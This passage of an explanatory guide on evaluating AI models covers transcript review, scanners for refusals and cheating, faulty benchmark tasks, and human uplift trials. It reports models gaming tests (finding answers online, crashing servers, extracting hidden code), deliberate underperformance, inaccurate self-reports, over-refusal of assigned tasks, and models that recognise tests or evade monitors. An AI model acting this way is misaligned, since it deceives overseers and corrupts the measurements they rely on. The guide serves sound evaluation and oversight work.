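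Evaluators should keep the final files as well as the transcripts. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. After each trial, the insurer's evaluator should save the finished spreadsheets, the messages on the mail server and a copy of the records program's database.

### When the model is no longer available

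Outsiders cannot rerun some evaluations because they never had access to the model. Biderman and colleagues describe how Llama's developers had to copy scores for two rival models, PaLM and Chinchilla, from reports by those models' developers. Once a provider withdraws a hosted model, later evaluators cannot rerun its evaluations either.

If the weights are public, another team can keep a copy and try to reproduce the original answers word for word. They would need the same prompts, software and numerical precision, and possibly the same hardware. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) proposes a method that brings outputs at different precisions closer together, but the method does not guarantee identical text. Word-for-word reproduction is useful for auditing individual answers. Confirming an average score only requires a new score that matches the original within the expected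 statistical error.

A hosted model's exact text is hard to reproduce even while the service is running, and once the model is withdrawn, nobody can run a new trial. Another team can still rescore the saved answers, recount the missing trials and recalculate the intervals. If the evaluator saved all five trials of each task, the team can also check how consistent the model was. It can't find out whether a better prompt would have helped. It can run the same protocol on the model's successor, but a different score would not show that the original result was wrong.

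The insurer's evaluator should therefore ask when the provider plans to retire the older model, and complete any reruns before that date.

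## Execution: reading the transcripts before trusting the score

The grader reported 120 successes in 200 tasks. It checked only the final files, so the evaluator does not yet know how the model produced them. Some successes may depend on a shortcut that won't exist in the company's real work, and some failures may have little to do with the model's ability.

### What a pass rate hides

| What the transcript shows | Grader's verdict | The wrong conclusion |
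|---|---|---|
| The model finds a finished copy of the spreadsheet in a shared folder and submits it | Success | It can repair spreadsheets |
| It refuses to write about a medical claim | Failure | It writes poor letters |
| The spreadsheet program returns an error at every attempt | Failure | It can't do the sums |
| It reads an ambiguous date as 3 April instead of 4 March | Failure | It can't fill in forms |
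| It writes that this looks like a test, then checks everything twice | Success | It will be as careful in daily use |

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of agent transcripts and compared the problems they found with those that other evaluators had published. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, they report that scores can err in both directions. In many agent evaluations, mistakes in using tools account for at least half of the failed tasks. Pass rates also don't distinguish between failures, even though some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

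*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), an early case study by AISI, shows how much refusals can distort a result. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine anonymised models, each of which attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in these were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered the apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

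Another model, B5, refused in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning about the provider's usage policy. Other models gave up by declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. AISI also found that two models had hardly used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set reasoning to "high". It couldn't tell from the transcripts how many more tasks the models would have solved without these problems, only that B4's pass rate was not a fair measure of its ability.

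### From a question to a finding in seven steps

Researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations have since written down a common procedure. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks on which a model had scored unexpectedly low.

1. **State the question.** The team wanted to know whether anything other than a lack of ability had lowered the score.
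2. **Prepare the logs.** They put the transcripts in one database with the scores and settings, and removed incomplete runs. An evaluator who is estimating a success rate still has to account for those runs.
3. **Read a sample by hand.** In several low-scoring transcripts, the agent called a key step too dangerous or stopped halfway.
4. **Refine the question and name the signals.** "Why did the agent fail?" became "Did refusals cause the failures?" The signals included open refusals and drifting onto other activities.
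5. **Build a scanner.** A scanner is a program or model that searches transcripts for a pattern. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so the team gave a model four written categories: no refusal, partial, indirect and critical.
6. **Validate it.** They compared the scanner's labels with a researcher's.
7. **Use the result.** An evaluator can rerun the affected tasks, repair them, or test whether refusals predict failure.

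For the third step, a purely random sample may miss the most informative cases. Dubois and colleagues suggest also choosing successes that took suspiciously few steps, trials that nearly reached a limit, and transcripts from models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The insurer's evaluator could add any task the model completed in some of its five trials and failed in others.

The categories need precise boundaries. On Cybench, some agents abandoned a task and blamed a broken environment, so the team added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal. The scanner also needs clear instructions, because an early version sometimes started solving the hacking task instead of labelling the transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend having the scanner explain each label and cite the relevant passage, which a person can check.

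The scanner's labels matched the researcher's on 99.0% of the 400 validation samples. Agreement would probably be lower on new transcripts, because the team revised the indirect category after seeing the errors and then checked the scanner against the same validation set. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives the scores for Claude Sonnet 4. Kirgis and colleagues advise validating on transcripts that nobody used to refine the categories.

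A scanner for rare behaviour is harder to validate. Suppose that 12 of the insurer's 120 successes were shortcuts, and that a scanner catches 90% of shortcuts but also flags 5% of honest successes. The scanner would flag about 11 shortcuts and 5 honest successes. A person can easily check those 16, but has to read unflagged transcripts to find what the scanner missed. Reading only a few gives weak evidence, because a person who read 20 of the 120 successes at random would have a one-in-ten chance of seeing none of the 12 shortcuts. With only 120 successes, the evaluator should read them all.

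CAISI had too many transcripts to review by hand. In its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models review each transcript and rate their confidence that it contains cheating on a scale of 1 to 10. CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a scanner that flags too much, such as every internet search, because people can discard false alarms but can't recover cases they never see. False alarms fell considerably once the reviewing models also received the intended solution.

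### A benchmark with 25 faulty tasks out of 50

In τ-bench Airline, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and must follow the company's policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined the results of 13 models. They looked first at tasks that almost no model passed and tasks on which the stronger models did relatively worse. They then used two models as judges to review the prompts, transcripts and answer keys, and checked every task by hand.

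Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing all 25 raised the average pass^5 (success in all five trials) from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two averages imply a pass^5 of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so removing them was bound to almost double the score. The corrected score could now be too high, because the judges were told to set aside every attempt that the grader had passed and so could not find tasks where the grader accepts bad work. Zhu and colleagues had already shown that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks.

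Deciding which tasks are faulty also takes judgement. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks, and the two teams agreed on 41. One model judge found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 that the researchers considered sound; the other found 24 and flagged 9 sound ones. The judges helped narrow the search, but accepting their labels without review would have removed too many tasks.

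In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. The transcripts also show that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash on these tasks, although their pass^5 scores were similar. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but an airline choosing between the two models would want to investigate further.

### Shortcuts and cheating

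In CAISI's *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. The definition does not depend on what the model intended. They searched CAISI's old transcripts and found these successes:

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
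| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code that only suits the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashing the server without using the assigned vulnerability | 4.8% |

The shares are lower bounds, because the scanner may have missed cases. The first three rows are based on few cases. CAISI found three cases by GPT-5 and one by o3 on Cybench, and two by o3 and five by o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few loopholes. GPT-4o, for example, sent a server endless random data until it stopped responding, which the grader accepted as a successful attack.

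Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess an answer on Cybench, and none succeeded. Since failed attempts don't raise the score, an evaluator who wants to correct the score should first check how many of the flagged trials passed. Failed attempts are still worth recording, because a later model might succeed.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The rates included 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to a news aggregator's summary, ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). These rates count attempts, so they aren't comparable with CAISI's rates of success. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and suggests that training methods matter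 more.

Asking a model what it did is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said a prohibited action was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

### How the treatment of shortcuts moves the score

Suppose that the insurer's evaluator confirms 12 shortcuts among the 120 successes, all involving finished spreadsheets that someone had left in a shared folder.

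| Treatment of the 12 | Score | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 108/200 = 54% | The instructions ruled out the shortcut |
| Drop | 108/188 = 57% | The evaluator left the loophole open, and the 12 tasks are typical of the rest |
| Count as successes | 120/200 = 60% | The company's folders contain such files, and it wants the model to use them |

The older model completed 108 tasks. If it took no shortcuts, the new model's 6-point lead disappears under the first treatment. But that treatment may be too harsh, because the new model might have repaired some of the spreadsheets if it had not found the copies. Dropping the tasks may be too generous if the new model took shortcuts mostly on hard ones.

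The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks with both models. Anthropic used two of these approaches when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. In the single-agent run, Anthropic marked three unintended solutions as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent run, it found 11 unintended solutions, blocked the leaked pages and reran those problems. The model solved eight of them properly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points.

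The insurer's registered plan has no rule for shortcuts, so the evaluator should add one before anyone sees the scores.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Shortcuts made a much larger difference when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

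| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement, because the result depends heavily on how evaluators detect and treat cheating. Dropping the attempts in which the model cheated leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The standard method gives the lowest figure, which may understate the model's ability because the method assumes that the model would have failed every task on which it cheated. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

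METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This was a reasonable fallback, but it made the conclusion depend partly on OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

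### When the model may know that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sometimes the evaluator reveals the test. For example, Dubois and colleagues note that error messages in AgentHarm, a safety benchmark, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Reading transcripts is a good way to find such clues.

Providers commonly measure how often a model writes that it may be in a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models. Claude Opus 4.8 also did so more than its recent predecessors, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, but data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic believes the Petri result is wrong. Test awareness is therefore hard to measure consistently even when a model states it.

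Studies disagree about whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which open-weight reasoning models' written remarks about being tested had little effect on their benchmark behaviour. In other experiments, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. If awareness does change behaviour in this way, a good safety score may partly result from the model recognising the test.

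A model can also behave differently without mentioning the test. The same paper cites work in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever writing that they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that leading models, when asked, can tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use at rates well above chance. A model may therefore be able to recognise a test even if nothing in its transcript shows that it has.

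AISI found similar gaps in the written reasoning when it studied cheating. Models often took a prohibited action without first reasoning about it, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for such actions because it determines when to reason at length. METR considers GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

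Providers can examine a model's internals as well as its transcripts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests in which researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. If behaviour changes under such an intervention, awareness may have affected the original result, although the intervention could also disturb other abilities. Outside evaluators who can only use the online service can't do this, but they can remove obvious clues that it's a test and compare the test transcripts with transcripts from real work. The insurer could use the three or four real cases suggested earlier for this comparison.

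### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty. An evaluator who read that transcript would know what happened, but a model could also give wrong answers without explaining why.

To look for sandbagging by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another Claude model grade transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious cases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging but warned that subtle, unstated sandbagging could easily escape notice. This method can therefore catch explicit sandbagging, but a clean result does not rule out the subtle kind.

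*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test from neuropsychology that does not depend on written reasoning. On multiple-choice questions with four options, someone who doesn't know the answers should get about 25% right. A score far below 25% suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. But when the researchers told small models to underperform, the models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks the third option will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly distributed, so its score will look like that of a model that doesn't know the answers.

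Further training seems more promising. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden ability, while prompting did not do so reliably. But the training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterward does not prove sandbagging. This matters less to an evaluator who only needs to know how capable the model is, because the higher score is the better estimate either way.

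### Would better benchmarks make this unnecessary?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee everything an agent will do in a long task, though they accept that a properly built benchmark would in theory have no shortcuts. The Cybench results support them. CAISI identified successful online searches for answers by o3 and GPT-5, but none by the nine other models in that comparison. A benchmark can therefore seem sound until a more capable model attempts it.

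Better design reduces the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests, but this never helped them because the benchmark restores the tests before grading. Transcripts can also show which rules need changing. After its review, CAISI told models on CVE-Bench that they could download the target's source code but had to use the assigned vulnerability.

A harder objection is that scanners bring back the problems of model judges and cost money that could pay for more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than extra runs. The τ-bench judges' false alarms show that even this easier job can still go wrong. Whether close reading is worth more than extra runs depends on the evaluation, but rerunning a task with a wrong answer key would only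 repeat the error.

AISI paid about £30 to scan 90 long transcripts for one statement. At that rate, scanning the insurer's 2,000 transcripts would cost about £670 per question, and probably less because office tasks are shorter. The evaluator can afford a few such questions, and should choose them after reading some transcripts by hand.

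## Studies of how much a model helps people

The evaluation so far has tested the model working alone. If the insurer instead keeps its clerks and gives them the model, it needs to know how much more they get done with it. Providers also need to know whether an untrained person could use a model to do something dangerous that they couldn't do otherwise. Answering either question requires a human uplift study, which compares people with and without access to a model.

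For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The interviewees discussed 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, three of which will probably stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had language models as well as the internet. Hong also co-wrote the interview study, so the two works are not fully independent.

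### The effect of access and the effect of use

Suppose the insurer randomly gives 100 clerks the model and leaves another 100 with their usual tools. Every clerk then works on the same difficult file, and 60 in the first group and 50 in the second complete it correctly. The effect of access is the difference between the groups as the evaluator assigned them:

effect of access = 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points

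But 20 clerks in the first group never open the model, and 10 in the second secretly use one on their phones. Access therefore raised the share of users from 10% to 80%, and the effect of use is:

effect of use = 10 points / (0.80 − 0.10) = 14 points

This second figure applies only to clerks who use the model if they have access and don't use it otherwise. Calculating it requires assuming that access changes the results only through use, and that nobody would use the model if denied access but not if given it. Statisticians call the first figure the intention-to-treat effect and the second the complier average causal effect.

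The evaluator should not simply compare users with non-users. If 52 of the 80 users in the first group succeed and 8 of the 20 non-users do, the gap is 25 percentage points, but the clerks who chose to use the model may have been better at the job to begin with.

The insurer needs to know the effect of access, because it can offer clerks the model but can't make them all use it. A provider worried about a criminal who would certainly use the model cares more about the effect of use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that adapts standards from medicine, economics and other fields, recommends making the effect of access the main result and the effect of use a secondary check.

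### Design

**Participants.** A study of biological risk can't recruit terrorists, so it has to use people of similar skill. Cost also limits the choice. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed had recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

Hong and colleagues recruited adults in the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The 127 who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, against a norm of 100, so the participants probably learned faster than most novices. But they did not want to cause harm, and had less reason to persist than someone who did.

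**The comparison group.** Studies need to define "without AI", because search engines now include AI-written answers. In the laboratory trial, the internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked chatbots, AI summaries, email and messaging. The AI group had the same resources plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

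This comparison shows how much AI helps someone who can't ask another person. AI might add less for someone with a knowledgeable friend. The comparison doesn't show what a new model adds to the models people already have, which may matter more to a provider deciding whether to release it. The evaluator should choose the comparison that matches the decision, as with the human baselines discussed earlier.

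Evaluators should assign participants to groups at random, because otherwise keener or more skilled people may end up in one group. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician assign participants using a public source of random numbers, separately for the morning and afternoon sessions. If the insurer's clerks share tips within their teams, the evaluator should randomly assign whole teams rather than individuals. The study will then need more people, because clerks in the same team will resemble one another, as tasks in a family do.

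Hong and colleagues registered one primary outcome in advance, which was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). This outcome resembles the threat more closely than any single task does, but people who fail one task count the same as people who fail all three.

**Sample size.** The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. On those assumptions, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Both sets of predictions were far too high, and the trial had too few successes to detect anything but a large effect.

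An ethics board approved the trial, and participants gave written consent and could withdraw without penalty. Advisers on biosecurity, virology and national security also reviewed the design and the risks of publishing the results. Such studies need both reviews because an experiment that is safe for its participants can still produce a report that helps an attacker.

### Implementation

All 153 participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. If only the AI group had been trained, any difference between the groups could have come from the training. Training also matters because people new to AI may get little help from it at first. One expert interviewed suggested that a novice might fail today and succeed after six months of practice.

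The task materials stated goals but gave no instructions, because written instructions would have replaced some of the help the study was meant to measure. A pilot should show whether people understand the goals and roughly how many succeed. One interviewee suggested first trying the materials on AI agents, which can reveal a broken task with little effort. But agents don't behave like people, so their results are a poor guide to how many people will succeed.

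Participants know whether they have a chatbot, but evaluators can keep this from the people who score their work. In the laboratory trial, participants submitted samples under secret codes, and two couriers who had no part in the scoring mixed the samples from both groups. The insurer's evaluator could remove names and chat logs from the finished files before grading.

The evaluator should also fix the model version and settings, including the safeguards, for the whole study. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so their result concerns what the models can contribute without those filters. However, they added new models during the study as companies released them.

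### Execution

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured difference | What the evaluator can do | What happened in the laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison group uses AI | Too small | Block AI tools, monitor use, let people admit it without penalty | 4 of the 69 who answered reported some use |
| The AI group doesn't use it | Too small | Train people and log their use | 2 of 77 left within 48 hours without using it; use by the others varied enormously |
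| The groups share advice | Usually too small | Separate the groups or assign whole teams | The groups worked in separate spaces |
| People drop out | Either direction | Keep everyone in the main analysis and compare dropout between groups | 13 of 77 in the AI group and 12 of 76 in the internet group left or missed too many sessions |
| The model changes | Unclear which version caused it | Secure a fixed version or log every change | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 joined during the study |

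Incentives can make the first problem worse. A bonus for success encourages participants to try hard, as a real attacker would, but it also encourages the comparison group to cheat. Paskov and colleagues report that some researchers offer an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules. Removing those who confess makes the groups less comparable, so an analysis without them should only be secondary. Hong and colleagues reached the same conclusions with and without the four people who reported using AI.

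Participants who know which group they are in can also change how hard they try. Those without AI may get discouraged, or work harder to show they can manage without it. In the laboratory trial, both groups reported similar effort and frustration, which is some evidence that this did not happen.

Unannounced model updates may be hard to notice. While designing a study, one interviewee found that the same model had begun refusing many more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the result applies to a changing product rather than a single version of the model.

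### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

| Outcome | AI group minus internet group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | −1.4 points | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Cell culture | +13.6 points | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 points | −14.9 to 9.2 |
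| Virus production | +6.3 points | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 points | −5.6 to 13.4 |
| Pipetting (preliminary task) | +4.2 points | −8.6 to 16.9 |

The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.025). But participants attended sessions after random assignment, so these subgroups may differ in other ways. The researchers did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes, and a Bonferroni correction would require p to be below 0.0125.

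Success rates miss partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group than in the comparison group. In a Bayesian analysis, the estimated probability that AI helped people advance was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The participants' behaviour may partly explain why this didn't lead to more completed work. In the cloning task, people with AI asked for materials sooner but requested the right ones at about the same rate, because the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although people who uploaded more images or used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture.

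### The Bayesian estimate

Because only nine people completed the core tasks, the researchers fitted another statistical model after seeing the results. It combines the successes and failures from all five tasks, allows for differences in participants' skill, and assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related. Results from cell culture can therefore influence the estimate for a task with few successes.

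This gave two ratios, each comparing the success rate with AI to the rate without it:

- **The three core tasks together:** 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helps.
- **A "typical" task of the same general kind:** 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps.

The first ratio is above 1 even though slightly fewer people in the AI group completed the core tasks. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the other results and on the assumption that the tasks have something in common. The second ratio extends that assumption to untested tasks. If 20% of novices succeeded at such a task with the internet alone, the estimated success rate with AI would be about 28%, with an interval of 15% to 52%.

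The estimate suggests that modest help is more likely than none, and that a fourfold increase on a typical task is unlikely. But it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be, and five tasks are a small sample for predicting the result on a sixth.

### What a null result supports

A null result can mean that AI doesn't help or that the study was too small to detect a benefit. Under the usual formula, with equal groups and a 6% base rate, this trial has 80% power only for a difference of about 11 percentage points or more. That estimate is slightly optimistic because the formula is inaccurate with so few successes. Hong and colleagues calculated 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, but only 36% power to detect a doubling.

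The interval is more informative than the p-value. Its upper end is 6.9 points, so the data are compatible with AI doubling the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, and also with AI making people less successful. The trial is evidence against an increase as large as 10 points, but it can't rule out one of 5 points. An evaluator who wants to show that a model adds little should decide before the study how large an increase would cause concern, and choose a sample size that could rule it out.

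The trial also didn't test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project, because they had a working laboratory and did separate exercises, some of them simplified. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because more skilled users, specialised models or added tools might produce better results.

Even so, the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, according to a personal post for METR by one of the trial's authors. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A model's high score on expert questions is evidently not enough to predict that a novice will succeed in the laboratory.

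### Documentation

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines based on five principles. Four are forms of validity: construct, internal and external validity, and whether the statistics support the conclusion. The fifth covers transparency and whether others can repeat and verify the work. The paper also offers a template for wording a claim, which asks for the population, the kind of AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparison, the period and the limits. Applied to the laboratory trial, it could produce this:

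*Among 153 novices in the Boston area, access to mid-2025 language models changed the completion rate for three core laboratory tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with internet access without AI, over eight weeks. Claims about other people, models or complete projects need further evidence.*

The main analysis should include all participants in their assigned groups. Hong and colleagues did this by counting the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions as not completing the study. They also reported results for the other 128.

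A report should list every deviation from the plan and when it happened. On day two of the laboratory trial, the researchers relaxed the rule for moving on from the first task. After the study, they lowered the threshold for success in virus production to match what their own staff could achieve. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to a small number of successes. They made these changes before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have made them to favour one group.

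The guidelines recommend collecting baseline data before random assignment, but the trial ran its baseline surveys in the fifth session, when participants' attitudes to AI could already reflect the group they were in. The guidelines also call for clear disclosure of support from AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry association, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

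A more debatable recommendation in the guidelines is to use a p-value threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people per group at the usual two-sided threshold and about 540 at the stricter one. The stricter threshold protects against false claims of benefit, but if a safety study's sample size stays the same, it also makes a real increase in danger easier to miss, which may be the worse error. Evaluators can avoid relying on either threshold by reporting the confidence interval and stating which effects would change the decision.

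According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies. For now, the guidelines are more useful as a checklist than as a pass-or-fail standard.

Security concerns can prevent full publication of a study, but they don't justify omitting basic facts. One interviewed expert complained that providers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Providers can publish the time allowed, the participants' background and the comparison group's tools, and show the sensitive task materials only to approved reviewers.

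### Developers who would not work without AI

In METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers mattered less and a small group could provide a useful estimate.

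The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. A study that relied on their estimates would have reached the opposite conclusion.

This design would not have suited the laboratory trial, because a novice who learns a technique with AI still knows it when the AI is gone. It has also become harder to use with developers. In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up in which more developers were unwilling to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the study would underestimate AI's effect. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on any one task.

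In the follow-up study, METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the data weak evidence about the size of the speedup and decided to change the study's design.

The insurer could have the same problem if its clerks already depend on AI. One solution from the interviews is a gradual rollout. If the company can't train all its offices in the same month, it can draw lots to decide which ones get the model first and compare them with those still waiting. Nobody has to give up a tool, and the participants are the people the company wants to know about. But the comparison ends once every office has the model, so it can't measure long-term effects.

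### Slow trials and fast releases

One fair criticism of uplift trials is that they are obsolete by the time they are published. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its report is dated February 2026. According to the METR post, four leading models launched during the trial, and companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A team of four worked on the trial for over a year, and it cost $1.9 million. To repeat a trial on the next model, evaluators have to recruit new participants, which rerunning a benchmark doesn't require.

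The post's reply is that trials don't need to cover every release. It proposes running one about every six months to check whether benchmarks predict real help, and using benchmarks for the models in between. Adding another model to a trial costs relatively little once the participants are there. The trial also produced an estimate of how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

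This is a good argument for repeated trials, but a single trial can't show what benchmark score corresponds to a given amount of help, which would take several trials with models of different ability. The laboratory trial is hard to match to any one score because participants could switch freely between models from three companies. Later trials could assign people to particular models, though each additional group would need enough participants of its own. Even the estimate of how well novices do without AI will become outdated as the internet and people's skills change.

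The objection applies more strongly to null results than to positive ones. If an older model clearly helped novices, a more capable successor with the same safeguards would probably help them too. But a null result for the older model is only weak evidence that the successor wouldn't help them.

Waiting for the next trial also carries a risk. The post's author accepts that risk for models whose provider can tighten the safeguards later, as long as the danger in the meantime is tolerable. But if anyone can download a model's weights, the evidence has to come before the release, because the provider can't take the weights back after a trial finds a problem.

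## Documentation: writing the report

The insurer's evaluator now has the scores, the logs and a list of problems from the transcripts. The company's managers will see almost none of this material. They depend on the report, as does anyone who later checks the result, and they need to be able to do three things with it:

- **Understand the claim.** They should learn which system did what kind of work, and under what conditions.
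- **Judge the inference from the score to the claim.** They should see the evidence that the tasks represent office work in general and that the grader is sound.
- **Repeat the work.** If they can't repeat some part of it, they should learn which part and why.

### The contents, in order

The report should open with its conclusion in two or three sentences, because some readers will stop there. The evidence can follow in this order:

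1. **Purpose and construct.** The evaluator names the decision, the claim and what the construct excludes. They also state which result would have led to a different conclusion, so that readers can see whether anyone moved the threshold.
2. **Tasks, with examples.** Readers need the number of tasks, their source and at least one complete example with an answer. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. As Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or planning.
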